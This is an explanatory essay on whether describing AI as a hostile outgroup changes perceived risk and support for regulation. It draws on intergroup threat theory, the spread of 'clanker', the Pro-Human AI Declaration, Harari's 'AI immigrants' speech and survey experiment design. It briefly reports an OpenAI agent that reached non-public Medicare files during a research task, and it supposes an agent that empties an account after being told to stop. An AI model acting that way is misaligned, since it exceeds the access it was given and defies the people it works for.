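# Does framing AI as an outgroup change how people see its risks and what policy they support?

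## What does it mean to frame AI as an outgroup?

Outgroup framing of artificial intelligence (AI) describes AI systems as a group separate from humans and opposed to them. A speaker might say that "they" are taking our jobs, are spoiling our culture and will slip out of our control, much as people talk about a rival nation. Most talk about AI instead treats it as a tool, a product or something a company has done. Whether outgroup framing changes how dangerous people think AI is, and which rules they want for it, is a question that draws on social science ideas about groups and framing.

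Social psychologists call a group that a person counts as "us" an ingroup, and a group that the person counts as "them" an outgroup. Everyone belongs to several ingroups. A supporter at a football match shares one with fans of the same team and a wider one with everybody in the stadium. Which one matters can change within a minute, depending on whether people are talking about the opposing team or about people who hate football. Humanity as a whole can also be an ingroup, though people rarely encounter a non-human outgroup in daily life.

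People can divide themselves into "us" and "them" on very little basis. In experiments published from the early 1970s, Henri Tajfel and his colleagues sorted strangers into two groups on trivial grounds, such as which painter they preferred, and then asked them to share out resources. People favoured their own group, sometimes even when this left it with less than it could have had. People also tend to see members of an outgroup as more alike than members of their own group. Both findings come from groups of humans, so people may not react to machines in the same way. But they make it plausible that people could see AI as an outgroup, because an outgroup can form without a history of conflict and the word "AI" already lumps together chatbots, delivery robots and phone menus.

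A frame is a way of describing something that emphasizes some facts and leaves out others. It determines who is the subject of the sentence, what counts as the problem and, often, what would count as a solution. A framing effect is a change in opinion caused by how something is described, when the thing itself hasn't changed.

### One piece of news, four ways

The same incident can be described in very different ways. In September 2026 the Australian government revealed that an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks in many steps with little supervision, had hacked the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent reached both public and non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). This happened in June, while the agent was on a health research task (Health Tech World, *OpenAI agent hacks government health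 portal*, 2026). A plain version would be "In June an OpenAI agent on a health research task got into Australia's Medicare statistics portal and opened non-public files." Here are four other versions.

| Frame | The news, rewritten | Who acts | Who is to blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival group | "In June the AIs broke into our health system and went through files we had kept from them." | Machines, as a body | The machines |
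| Tool | "In June someone using AI software for health research pulled non-public files from the Medicare statistics portal." | A human user | The user, or whoever left the portal open |
| Company's product | "In June OpenAI's software broke into the Medicare statistics portal, and OpenAI took months to tell the government." | A company | The company and its managers |
| Foreign country's weapon | "In June American AI penetrated an Australian government system." | Another state | That state |

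Each rewriting adds an unstated assumption. The rival-group version refers to the one agent as a group and to Australians as "we". The tool version adds a human user and leaves out the steps the agent took itself. The weapon version hints at an order from Washington, but a health research task is no evidence of one. Depending on the version, the remedy is to keep the machines out, lock the portal, penalise the company, or stop buying from abroad.

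Journalists made this kind of choice in their headlines that day. Coker's headline has the agent as its subject. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, left out the word "agent" and attributed the hack to OpenAI. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, led with the months OpenAI took to disclose the breach. Hollingworth reported that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the same complaint to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. None of the three headlines frames AI as a rival group. In Coker's, the agent does something wrong, but it belongs to a company rather than to a group of machines.

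### Danger, agency and "them"

Framing AI as an outgroup means describing it as "them". People often confuse this with describing AI as dangerous or as an agent, but a speaker can use any of these three descriptions without the others.

People can call AI dangerous, even extremely dangerous, without treating it as an enemy, just as they do with asbestos. A hospital does this when it warns its staff about an unreliable diagnostic program. Senator Bernie Sanders told the US Senate in December 2026 that AI was a "national emergency", and cited experts who warn that the existence of the human race could be in jeopardy without safeguards. But the people he set against ordinary Americans were "big tech oligarchs", as Novak reported in *Bernie Sanders Has Had Enough of This Damn AI Apocalypse* (2026).

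Calling AI an agent means that it pursues goals and acts on its own, which need not make it hostile. Guide dogs and good employees are agents, and they are on our side. Some people also credit AI with an inner life, which takes them even further from hostility. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, barred users from "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". The A.V. Club mocked the rule in *Anthropic updates policies to outlaw "abusing" its imaginary friends*. Elon Musk took the other side and treated the machine as a possible victim: "Cruelty to something that believes it is experiencing pain is not ok," he wrote, in a post that Novak quoted in *Elon Musk Has More Empathy for Robots Than Humans* (2026).

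A speaker frames AI as an outgroup by describing a human "we", a separate class of machines, and a conflict between the two. Describing AI as dangerous and able to act on its own is not enough. Films such as *The Terminator* give humanity a malicious enemy, but some scholars who take the prospect of an AI takeover seriously expect it to be a by-product of a system pursuing goals that have nothing to do with us. The historian Yuval Noah Harari comes close to outgroup framing, though in measured prose, when he speaks of "AI immigrants".

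AI can also be framed as an outgroup when it poses no serious danger. In a video that circulated in July 2025, a man and a woman drive past a small delivery robot that has stopped on a patch of grass beside a road. They point and shout that it is filthy and that someone should get "these" off the streets, then call it a clanker three times. The robot threatens nobody, but they treat it as part of an outgroup by expressing disgust, lumping it in with others like it ("these") and claiming a say over what belongs on the streets.

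### "Clanker"

The word *clanker* is older than *Star Wars*, to which journalists usually trace it. Its entry in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction goes back to August 1958, when William Tenn, surveying film robots for *Popular Electronics*, wrote of "brainy clankers" with no obvious malice. By 1965 the word could mean an enemy. In Fred Saberhagen's story "Stone Place", a speaker describes clankers that drift in or charge in a wave and "get at us hand-to-hand". In Frederik Pohl's *Gateway* (1977), a patient uses the word to insult his machine therapist.

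The insult "clanker" gained an audience through *Star Wars*. Soldiers in the 2005 video game *Republic Commando* use it for enemy battle droids, and the animated series *The Clone Wars* took it up in 2008. According to the linguist Adam Aleksic, cited by Rolling Stone India, the joke then grew on a *Star Wars* forum on Reddit. The word began to spread widely in early July 2025, according to Gizmodo's *15 TikTok Videos About Clankers, a New Slur for Robots*. DrydenWire's *Dictionary.com Reveals 2025 Word Of The Year* (2025) reported that Dictionary.com had shortlisted it for word of the year. By then its meaning had widened from robots to include bots, generative AI and other software, such as automated voices on the phone.

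It is hard to judge how much hostility lies behind the word "clanker". Gizmodo described the new insults as mostly tongue-in-cheek. Prospect's *Is it okay to say clanker?* (2025) described them as more earnest, expressing a fear that AI will replace people in entry-level office jobs, and quoted a typical message: "Them clankers taking all our jobs." The same joke can be both playful and fearful, so the word's popularity is poor evidence of how many people feel that machines are an enemy.

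Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, soon used the word "clanker" to promote a bill. In a post on X on 30 July 2025, which IBTimes UK reproduced, he asked his followers whether they were sick of yelling "REPRESENTATIVE" into the phone, and promised that under his new bill "you don't have to talk to a clanker" if you don't want to. He and Jim Justice, a Republican senator from West Virginia, had introduced the bill, the U.S. Senate's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (2025), the day before, and it went to the Senate's commerce committee.

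The adversary in the post is a machine, but the bill's penalties fall on employers. Its official long title is about employers who move call centres overseas and does not mention AI. According to the summary in Office of Senator Ruben Gallego's *Gallego, Justice Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2025), companies would have to report such moves to the Department of Labor. The department would publish a list, and firms on it would lose access to new federal awards. The bill would also require call centres to disclose that a caller is dealing with AI and, on request, to transfer the call to a centre in the United States. The department would have to report on jobs lost to AI in customer service. Gallego evidently thought that presenting a machine as the adversary would promote the bill better, but nobody compared his post with one that left the word out, so the episode does not show whether he was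 right.

In *It's 2025, the year we decided we need a widespread slur* (2025), an NPR report carried by Michigan Public, Aleksic agreed that the word "clanker" creates an outgroup and an us-versus-them mindset. But a slur demeans people by pushing them down a scale on which they already have a place. Robots have no place on that scale, so anyone who wants to demean them this way must first put them there, which, as Aleksic said, "brings them up to the level of humans". In his view, people who say "clanker" give robots more personality than robots have. Prospect noted that some programmers were pleased for this reason. Aleksic's argument is a good account of what the word presupposes, but a linguist's reading of a meme cannot establish whether people who use the word really come to credit machines with more of a mind.

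### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

"Clanker" names a machine as the adversary and only implies a "we", whereas the best-known organised campaign of 2026 names humans as the "we" and only implies the adversary. The campaign is based on *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which a coalition finalised in New Orleans between 26 and 28 January. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published it on 4 March. The unusually varied backers include Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, trade unions, evangelical leaders and groups such as Pause AI.

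In the preamble, "we" means all of humanity. Humanity "faces a fork in the road", and one path is a "race to replace" people, first as creators, carers and companions and then in most jobs. Companies are running this race, although a quick reader might take it for a contest between humans and machines. Power concentrates in "unaccountable institutions and their machines", a phrase that makes the machines the institutions' property. On the better path, AI consists of "trustworthy and controllable AI tools".

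The 33 principles that follow mostly keep to this. They would prohibit the development of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. They call for an off-switch on powerful systems, legal liability for developers when their systems are defective, and criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. One principle comes closer to setting humans apart from AI. It would deny AI systems legal personhood and says nobody should design a system so that it deserves personhood, but it does not present AI as an enemy.

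The coalition's spokesmen are blunter about the adversary. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's press release, quotes the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, calling the movement "an immune response to Silicon Valley's reckless race-to-replace humans" and warning of "a handful of billionaires and their machines". An immune response is a reaction to a foreign body, so this is strong outgroup language, and it is aimed at people. The release also reports polling in which 83% agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI and 77% that companies must not exploit children through emotional attachment to AI. Few people would reject either statement, and the figures don't compare responses to a text that blames machines with responses to one that blames firms.

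The campaign group Ekō then took the declaration to the public. Its petition page, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), opens with Elon Musk and Sam Altman "racing to see who can conquer AI first" while "we are their test subjects". The same words head a sister page, *Stop the Race to Replace Humans* (2026). Another version, *Pro Human Declaration*, claims AI for the public: "It belongs to all of us – not just a few billionaires." The petition does ask for laws against "runaway AI", and a hurried reader may well come away with a picture of humans against machines. But the petition's language is only close to outgroup framing, because it presents AI as a prize or shared property rather than a rival group. A rise in support among its readers would therefore be weak evidence that calling AI "them" works.

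### What hangs on the choice

Framing AI as an outgroup is tempting for people who want safety policy, meaning rules to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, such as testing, incident reporting and limits on development. Warnings about advanced AI are abstract, and a common enemy could make people take the danger seriously and back such rules. But the rules bind people and firms. A court cannot fine "the AIs", and a company in trouble might be glad to see the public direct its anger at the software. One of the declaration's principles forbids the use of AI as a "liability shield", which seems intended to address this problem. The Medicare case shows the same difficulty. Albanese objected to the delay, which a duty to report incidents would address, but the rival-group version of the news omits the delay because it leaves out the company.

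Other people worry that some of the hostility may be directed at humans. Some "clanker" skits copy racist scenes, and talk of intruders who take our jobs has long been used against foreigners. Senator Justice, promoting the call-centre bill, said that people who phone for help should not have to "deal with AI robots or be routed to someone across the world". That remark groups a machine with a foreign worker as outsiders and omits the employer who chose them.

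## How do realistic and symbolic threats apply to AI?

Talk of AI as an intruder that takes jobs and changes the culture fits a pattern social psychologists first described among human groups. Intergroup threat theory holds that people become more hostile to an outgroup when they see it as a threat. The psychologist Walter Stephan and his colleagues developed the theory, originally called integrated threat theory, and researchers have often used it to study attitudes to immigrants and ethnic minorities.

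A realistic threat is a perceived danger to a group's safety, jobs, resources or power. A symbolic threat is a perceived danger to its values, identity, way of life or distinctiveness. Villagers perceive a realistic threat if they expect newcomers to push down wages, and a symbolic threat if they expect the newcomers to let the village church fall empty.

Either kind of threat can affect the whole group or an individual member, who experiences it "by virtue of their group membership" (*Reductions in perceived COVID‐19 threat amid UK's mass public vaccination programme*). A villager who fears that a newcomer will take his job perceives an individual threat, while one who fears that newcomers will win control of the council perceives a group threat.

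People can feel threatened by a group even when the danger isn't real. *Testing Intergroup Threat Theory* (Makashvili, Vardanashvili and Javakhishvili, 2018) cites a German study in which negative attitudes to immigrants were linked to how large people thought the immigrant share of the population was, not to its actual size. If the same holds for AI, a speaker could make people feel more threatened by AI even if the technology hadn't changed.

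According to *Intergroup Threats* (Stephan and Stephan, 2016), some people are more prone than others to perceive a threat from another group, and those who already dislike the group find it more threatening. Perceived threat also depends on past relations between the groups, the contact their members have had, and the circumstances in which they meet. Stephan and Stephan expect threatened people to think worse of the outgroup, think less clearly, feel fear and anger, and often discriminate or attack. The outgroup may then retaliate. Under some conditions, though, a threat leads both sides to try to resolve their conflict.

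Only some of the things that make human groups feel threatened by each other apply to AI. Humans have no history of war with AI outside fiction, and chatbots do not organise retaliation when people insult them. But people vary in how easily they feel threatened, and many now have daily contact with AI. Experiments have also raised perceived threat from robots by changing what people learn about a robot's abilities.

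### How closely threat and hostility go together

*Intergroup threat and outgroup attitudes* (Riek, Mania and Gaertner, 2006) combined 95 samples from earlier research on human groups. It found that five kinds of perceived threat, including realistic and symbolic threat, were each associated with more negative attitudes toward the outgroup.

One study, *Prejudice and Feeling of Threat towards Syrian Refugees*, found that prejudice had a correlation of 0.38 with realistic threat and 0.40 with symbolic threat, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Neither kind of threat was a very good predictor of prejudice. The two correlated more strongly with each other, at 0.60, so people who thought refugees endangered their livelihood tended to think refugees endangered their values too.

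A correlation between perceived threat and dislike of a group doesn't show which comes first. Someone who dislikes a group may agree with any unflattering statement about it, including that it poses a threat. Makashvili and colleagues raise this doubt about the older questionnaires, which included items such as "Blacks have more economic power than they deserve in this country". They also note that Riek and colleagues found a lack of experiments on realistic and symbolic threats.

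So they ran an experiment with an invented outgroup, which participants could not already dislike. They gave 589 Georgian students what looked like a newspaper article about the "Abirians", described as an ethnic group in the Gaza Strip. In one version, the United Nations planned to settle the Abirians in Georgia, where they would compete for jobs and university places and might spread hepatitis C. Another version kept the settlement plan but emphasized the Abirians' mixed religions and support for same-sex marriage. A control version described them neutrally. The students then said how far they would accept Abirians in various roles.

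Both kinds of threat made the students keep a greater distance. For the closest roles (spouse, boss, child's teacher), the average distance on a 5-point scale was 2.82 in the control group, 3.39 after the realistic threat and 3.47 after the symbolic one. Each increase has a Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation) of a little over 0.6, where 0.2 is conventionally considered small. The effects of the two threats did not differ significantly. However, the control article never mentioned that the Abirians were coming to Georgia, so part of the effect may come from the prospect of any newcomers.

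Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, did find a difference between the two kinds of threat, but in a simulated town where a language model played all 25 inhabitants. They split the inhabitants into two groups and repeatedly gave them statements such as "You strongly feel physically threatened by Group B". Realistic threat had about twice the effect of symbolic threat on the rate of hostile acts, and symbolic threat added nothing when realistic threat was present. A language model has learned how groups behave from what people write about them, so this is weaker evidence about humans than answers from real students. It remains unclear which kind of threat matters more between human groups, and even less clear which matters more between humans and machines.

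### Sorting the harms of AI

Most of the harms people expect from AI fit the scheme. The table shows what seems to be the main kind of threat in each, with an example at each level.

| Harm | Kind of threat | To one person | To a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | Realistic | A bookkeeper loses her salary | Human workers lose their bargaining power |
| Loss of control | Realistic | An AI agent empties a man's account after he tells it to stop | Nobody can correct or switch off the systems that run an economy |
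| Misuse by criminals | Realistic | A cloned voice talks a pensioner out of his savings | A gang uses AI to shut down a country's hospitals |
| Biased decisions | Realistic | A program turns down a good applicant for a loan | Lenders' programs turn down one ethnic group more often than others |
| Decline of human art | Symbolic | An illustrator no longer sees the point of drawing | Most new songs and novels have no human author |
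| Intimacy with chatbots | Symbolic | A man finds that his wife confides in a chatbot instead of him | Love and friendship between humans lose their special place |

The second column simplifies, because the same concern can be realistic, symbolic or both. Work gives people a sense of who they are as well as a wage, so a translator who loses her clients to a machine may miss the craft more than the money. The decline of human art also costs illustrators their income. A parent who worries about a teenager's chatbot may be thinking of the child's safety, which is a realistic threat. Someone who says in a survey that AI threatens artists could mean a realistic threat, a symbolic one or both.

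### Harari's "AI immigrants"

In January 2026, Yuval Noah Harari gave a speech to leaders at the World Economic Forum in Davos that touches almost every part of this scheme. He told them that AI is an agent and not just another tool, "a knife that can decide by itself whether to cut salad" or commit murder. He said their countries would soon face an immigration crisis in which the immigrants would be "millions of AIs" (transcript in Digital Watch, *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, 2026). He said people who worry about human immigrants usually argue that they "might take jobs, might change the local culture, might be politically disloyal". He was sure this would be true of AI, though he wasn't sure it was true of all human immigrants.

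His claim that AI immigrants will take many human jobs describes a realistic threat to the group, though each worker who expects to be replaced also faces an individual threat. His claim that AI immigrants will completely change the culture of every country describes a symbolic threat to the group.

Religion, like culture, can face a symbolic threat from AI. Harari argued that AI will take over anything made of words, and that Judaism gives the highest authority to words in books. AI can remember all the words in all the Jewish books, which no human can do. He asked what happens to such a religion "when the greatest expert on the holy book is an AI". He also imagined AIs founding a religion of their own, with priests and missionaries. The group under threat here is believers rather than humanity as a whole.

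Harari said that some people don't like it when their son or daughter dates an immigrant, and asked what they would think of an AI boyfriend. This is a symbolic threat to an individual, specifically the parent, since the daughter may be happy with the relationship.

The claim about political loyalty differs from the others because the rival is another group of humans, and the machines only serve them. He said the AI immigrants will probably be loyal to a corporation or government "across the ocean", most likely in China or the United States. This is a realistic threat to the group because it concerns the country's power and security. A listener in Paris who accepts the claim has a reason to distrust the United States or China, but no particular reason to distrust a French AI.

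Harari based the speech on a larger symbolic threat, to human identity. He argued that people have long defined themselves by their capacity to think, and that if thinking means putting words in order, AI already does it better than many people. Irene Tracey, the neuroscientist who chaired the session, replied that people are used to machines that outdo them. She said that a car is faster than any human, but people would still value Usain Bolt's sprint more than a robot's. Harari answered that humans never defined themselves by running because they always knew cheetahs could outrun them.

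If he is right, a machine threatens a group's identity only when it excels at something the group defines itself by. An AI that writes poetry would then disturb poets more than it disturbs plumbers. The threat could also fade if people came to define themselves by something else, and Harari himself suggested feelings and wisdom that words cannot express.

Harari didn't use outgroup framing throughout. He promised benefits as well as problems, and the benefits included AI doctors and teachers. His "we" means humanity in the passage on words but "your country" in the passage on immigrants. Reporters could choose which threat to stress, and The Christian Post put religion first in its headline, *Historian Yuval Harari warns AI will take over religion, law and jobs* (2026). The speech shows how someone can apply the language of immigration to AI, but it isn't evidence that the language makes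 listeners more afraid.

### Where the scheme fits badly

When someone misuses AI, the threat comes from a person. If a pensioner loses his savings to a swindler who used a cloned voice, any outgroup he blames should be swindlers. Surveys can mix concern about such people with concern about AI itself. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) measured Americans' concerns about AI with eight items and combined them into a single score. One item describes a job threatened by AI, but others describe people spreading false photos and audio to influence an election, and AI-generated calls that manipulate people into giving up their Social Security numbers. A respondent who fears only other people's use of AI would still get a higher score for "concerns about AI".

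A program that learns from a firm's past hiring may reject women because the firm's managers used to, even if nobody intends it to. Such bias harms one group of humans and may benefit another, but no hostile group is behind it and no group of machines gains from it. Describing the problem as humans against AI therefore hides the division that matters, which is between groups of humans.

Loss of control could be the largest realistic threat, but it is harder to classify because the system, like the agent in the Medicare case, may have no hostile motive. The theory can still include it, since Makashvili and colleagues mention people with diseases as an outgroup that may elicit realistic threat, and people who carry an infection usually mean no harm.

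The predicted response fits AI less well. Anger can be useful between human groups because it may make the other side back down. An AI system that pursues a goal unrelated to humans has no reason to back down because people are angry. People would do better to test it, restrict it or not build it at all.

Realistic threat is also a very broad category in intergroup threat theory. Stephan and Stephan include frustration, embarrassment, confusion and feeling inept among the tangible harms that make it up. By that definition, a phone menu that keeps mishearing a caller and an AI system that could kill everyone both pose realistic threats. The theory sorts worries by kind, not severity, so it cannot determine which harms deserve priority.

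### What the questionnaires measure

*The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski, 2020) offers twelve survey items that researchers could use to test whether outgroup framing raises perceived threat. Three items each cover recognition, prediction, recommendation and decision-making. The study randomly assigned 891 people in Germany to think about AI in loans, hiring or medicine. They rated how threatening they found different applications, from 1 (non-threatening) to 5 (very threatening). In the medical version, for example, respondents rated applications that "recommend a medical treatment" and applications that decide on one.

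People worried far more about AI that makes decisions than about AI that gives advice. In medicine, the average score was 2.30 for AI that recommends a treatment and 4.02 for AI that decides on one. The gap was smaller in hiring (3.21 against 4.44) and in loans (3.10 against 4.14). The sample was unusually well educated, with 82% holding the highest German school-leaving certificate, so the averages may not hold for Germans in general.

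The scale comes from research on fear appeals, which are messages that try to persuade by frightening people, rather than from research on groups. None of its items mentions values, identity or a way of life. A patient might give AI decisions a 5 because the machine could choose the wrong drug, or because she believes only a human should make such a choice. The first reason is a realistic threat and the second is a symbolic one, but both produce the same score.

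Later adaptations are no better on this point. In *Validity and reliability of the Chinese version of Threats of Artificial Intelligence*, Cai, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested the scale on two samples of Chinese adults and found that a single factor fitted the answers best, so the items seemed to measure one general sense of threat. *Perceived AI empowerment and threat in relation to university students' dependence* drew on the scale for five items about students' use of AI, including "I am concerned that using AI may lead to unforeseen negative consequences". A student worried about any harm in the table above could agree with that item.

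Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2022) based their questions in *Did Artificial Intelligence Invade Humans?* on intergroup threat theory. They ran two experiments in China on people's willingness to accept medical AI. In the first, 446 people read about surgery by a human specialist, by a specialist with AI assistance or by an autonomous robot, and were told that the robot was as accurate as a specialist. Average willingness on a 5-point scale was 4.47 for the human, 3.85 for the human with AI and 3.40 for the robot. People also felt more nervous, worried and afraid about the robot, and these feelings statistically accounted for 17.3% of its lower acceptance.

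In the second experiment, 330 people read about a genetic test. Their willingness was 4.05 when a doctor interpreted the results with the help of AI and 3.63 when AI interpreted them alone. Zhou and colleagues estimated how much of this difference each type of threat explained.

| Type of threat | Sample item | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic, individual | "using this medical method would cause my personal data to be disclosed" | 26.9% |
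| Symbolic, individual | "my personal special condition will not be considered" | 12.5% |
| Realistic, group | "AI medical care will lead to a higher unemployment of health care workers" | 8.1% |
| Symbolic, group | "AI medical care will threaten the health care system of our country" | 5.6%, not distinguishable from zero |

On these figures, people choosing medical care think mainly of themselves. The low figure for symbolic threats to the group is little reason to think those threats are weak, because Zhou and colleagues measured them with a single item, about a threat to a country's health care system. That sounds like a realistic threat, since it concerns whether people can get treatment and not their values or identity.

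The items on individual symbolic threat are better because they express the feeling that a machine treats a person as a mere case. But a patient whose special condition is overlooked may also get the wrong treatment, which is a realistic harm. The percentages don't show that the threats caused the reluctance, because Zhou and colleagues randomly varied how much the AI did but only measured the threats. They also didn't describe AI to anyone as a rival group. They interpreted a preference for human doctors as a sign that people see AI as an outgroup, but people may simply be used to human doctors.

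Questions about robots sometimes come closer to measuring symbolic threat. The questionnaire in *Born to Fear the Machine?* separates personal unease ("Robots scare me") from worries about society ("Robots may make us even lazier"). The item about laziness at least concerns human character. A clearer measure of symbolic threat would be whether people think AI is eroding what makes humans special or changing the culture for the worse.

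Without such items, researchers could easily misjudge the effect of an outgroup message about culture. The message might convince people that machines are spoiling music and friendship without changing their answers about loans, hiring and medical data.

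## How can an experiment separate the outgroup frame from a plain warning?

To measure the effect of an outgroup message, researchers need a suitable comparison text as well as better survey questions. If they compare the message with a neutral text about AI, they can't tell whether readers reacted to AI being described as "them" or to the warning it contains.

### Random assignment and Cohen's d

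Suppose 400 people take an online survey. A computer randomly assigns half of them to read a warning about AI. The other half, the control group, read a neutral text of the same length. Everyone then rates how threatening AI is, from 1 to 7. The warning group averages 4.35 and the control group 4.00.

Some people worried about AI before reading the texts, but random assignment spreads them roughly evenly across the two groups. According to EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, researchers can therefore treat the difference between the groups as the effect of the texts, plus some random noise.

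Suppose the standard deviation, which measures how much people's answers vary, is 1.25. Cohen's d is then 0.35 divided by 1.25, or 0.28, a small effect. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random reader of the warning would give a higher rating than a random member of the control group about 58% of the time.

### Three changes at once

Suppose the warning was "The machines are coming for us" and the neutral text was about firms that use AI to sort their post. Only the warning describes a danger, presents machines as agents and divides the world into "them" and "us", so the d of 0.28 measures the effect of all three together. "Faulty AI software could kill thousands" might have had just as large an effect without an outgroup. The outgroup frame is confounded with the other two differences, meaning that researchers can't tell which of the three caused the result.

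Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of humanlike wording separately from the effect of describing danger, in an experiment with 815 people in the United States reported in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Four groups read explanatory articles about language models or recommendation systems, with or without humanlike language. The humanlike version of one passage said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other version said "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth group of 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Everyone answered questions about AI before and after reading.

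The humanlike wording made hardly any difference. With both technologies pooled, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. But the articles about catastrophic risks made people view AI's impact on society less favourably and trust safety testing less.

However, Hou and colleagues compared the fifth group only with its own earlier answers. They also asked different questions about safety testing before and after, so some of the change in those answers may come from the questions. The result on AI's impact is firmer because that question stayed the same. Humanlike wording also only approximates outgroup framing.

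### Crossing danger with description

Researchers can avoid the confound by varying the danger and the description separately and testing every combination. The six texts below describe invented incidents at a water company.

| Description | Low danger | High danger |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | "Water company staff used AI software that sent 2,000 homes the wrong bill." | "Water company staff used AI software that cut off a hospital's water for a day." |
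| Company | "An AI firm's product sent 2,000 homes the wrong bill." | "An AI firm's product cut off a hospital's water for a day." |
| Rival group | "The AIs sent 2,000 of our homes the wrong bill." | "The AIs cut off our hospital's water for a day." |

Each person reads one randomly chosen text. Researchers separate the effect of the outgroup frame from that of the danger by comparing the text that presents AI as a rival group with the one that presents it as a tool, since both describe the same incident. Campaigners may care more about comparing the rival-group text with the company text, which tests whether casting machines as the adversary works better than casting a firm in that role.

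The rival-group text also differs from the tool text in that its machines act on their own. A fourth description could control for this difference: "An AI agent, acting on its own, sent 2,000 homes the wrong bill." It has an agent but no "them" or "our", so comparing it with the rival-group text best isolates the effect of outgroup framing.

A crossed design also shows whether the effect of a description depends on how much the text stresses danger. In *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) gave 862 people in Germany an article about a medical chatbot. The article stressed either risks or progress, and described the chatbot in humanlike terms, machine-like terms or neither. Machine-like wording raised trust by about half a point on a 7-point scale when the article stressed risks, but had no effect when it stressed progress.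 A study that stressed only risks or only progress would have missed this difference. The experiment measured trust in AI rather than policy support, and none of its texts presented AI as a rival group.

### Beliefs that come with a word

Even in a crossed design, a word can change what readers believe about things the text doesn't mention. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, told 3,080 Americans about a country that was developing nuclear weapons. Some read that it was a democracy and others that it was not. Those who read "democracy" were more likely to think it was rich, mostly white and Christian, and allied with the United States. Any of these beliefs could have made them less willing to attack it.

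In the same way, readers of "the AIs" might assume that many systems acted together or that nobody could switch them off. Dafoe and colleagues recommend asking people about such background beliefs and checking whether the answers differ between versions. They also tested three ways to prevent the problem:

- Asking people to think about the situation in general terms didn't help.
- Stating the background facts in every version helped mainly with those facts.
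- A story in which chance decided the outcome worked best. In one version a gunman killed the president of a fragile democracy and the army took over, while in the other the president survived and so did the democracy.

It is hard to write a story in which chance decides whether AIs are a rival group, so researchers will mostly have to state the same facts in every version, such as how many systems were involved and whether the off switch worked.

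A campaigner who only wants to know whether a slogan works can ignore which other beliefs it prompts, but a psychologist who thinks the division into "us" and "them" causes the effect cannot. Neither should try to hold the feeling of threat constant, because any change in that feeling is part of the effect they are looking for. For example, the same wrong bill might seem more menacing when "the AIs" send it.

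### How many people a test needs

The power of a study is its chance of detecting an effect that exists. Researchers often aim for 80% power and a 5% significance level, which means a 5% chance of finding an effect when there is none. Each group then needs about 15.7/d² people.

The formula follows from how much averages vary by chance. With n people in each group, the difference between two averages has a standard error of √(2/n) standard deviations. A result is significant at the 5% level if the difference is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. A true effect of that size would be significant only half the time. To be significant 80% of the time, it has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. So d = 2.8 × √(2/n), which gives n = 2 × 2.8²/d², or about 15.7/d². Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared over D-Squared*, rounded the number up to 16 to make it easier to remember.

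Detecting an effect of d = 0.28 takes about 200 people per group, so the hypothetical survey of 400 was just large enough. Detecting a d of 0.1 takes about 1,570 per group. The Georgian experiment, which used an invented group called the Abirians, found effects a little above 0.6, and fewer than 45 people per group would usually be enough to detect effects that large. But that experiment compared a threat with no threat, and changing a few words about the same incident will probably have a much smaller effect.

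The crossed design in the table needs about 1,570 people for each description, or 4,700 in total, to detect an effect of d = 0.1. Testing whether the frame's effect differs by 0.1 between low and high danger would take nearly 19,000 people.

Many studies are designed to detect larger effects. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) reports a first experiment designed to have 95% power to detect a medium effect, conventionally a d of 0.5. That takes about 100 people per group, but a study of that size would miss an effect of 0.2 about seven times in ten, so a null result would not rule out a small effect.

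### When nearly everyone already agrees

Some AI rules are so popular that a message has little room to raise support for them (a ceiling effect). In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely US voters, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems.

Suppose an outgroup message raises this to 89%. For percentages, Lehr replaces the squared standard deviation with p × (1 − p), where p is the average of the two proportions. Here p is 0.875, so each group needs 15.7 × 0.875 × 0.125 / 0.03², or about 1,900 people, almost twice the institute's whole sample.

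Researchers learn more by asking about measures that divide people, because few people are left to persuade when support is already high. A three-point rise is harder to detect when opinion is evenly split than when support is high, because answers vary more. Detecting a rise from 50% to 53% would take more than 4,300 people per group. But a message that raises support from 86% to 89% has won over about a fifth of those who weren't in favour. If it won over the same share when support was at 50%, support would rise by almost 11 points, and about 340 people per group would be enough to detect the change.

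### Why a correlation is not enough

Surveys without random assignment can show only that perceived threat and policy support are correlated. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), for example, used a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans to examine whether perceived risk and trust predict support for slowing AI down or banning some kinds of it. Even if worried people are more likely to support a ban, making more people worried might not increase support for one.

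Seeing AI as dangerous and wanting strict rules for it may have the same cause, such as distrust of big companies. A message that made AI seem more dangerous without affecting that distrust might then leave support for strict rules unchanged. As with prejudice against human groups, the influence could also run the other way, and wanting strict rules could lead people to see AI as more dangerous.

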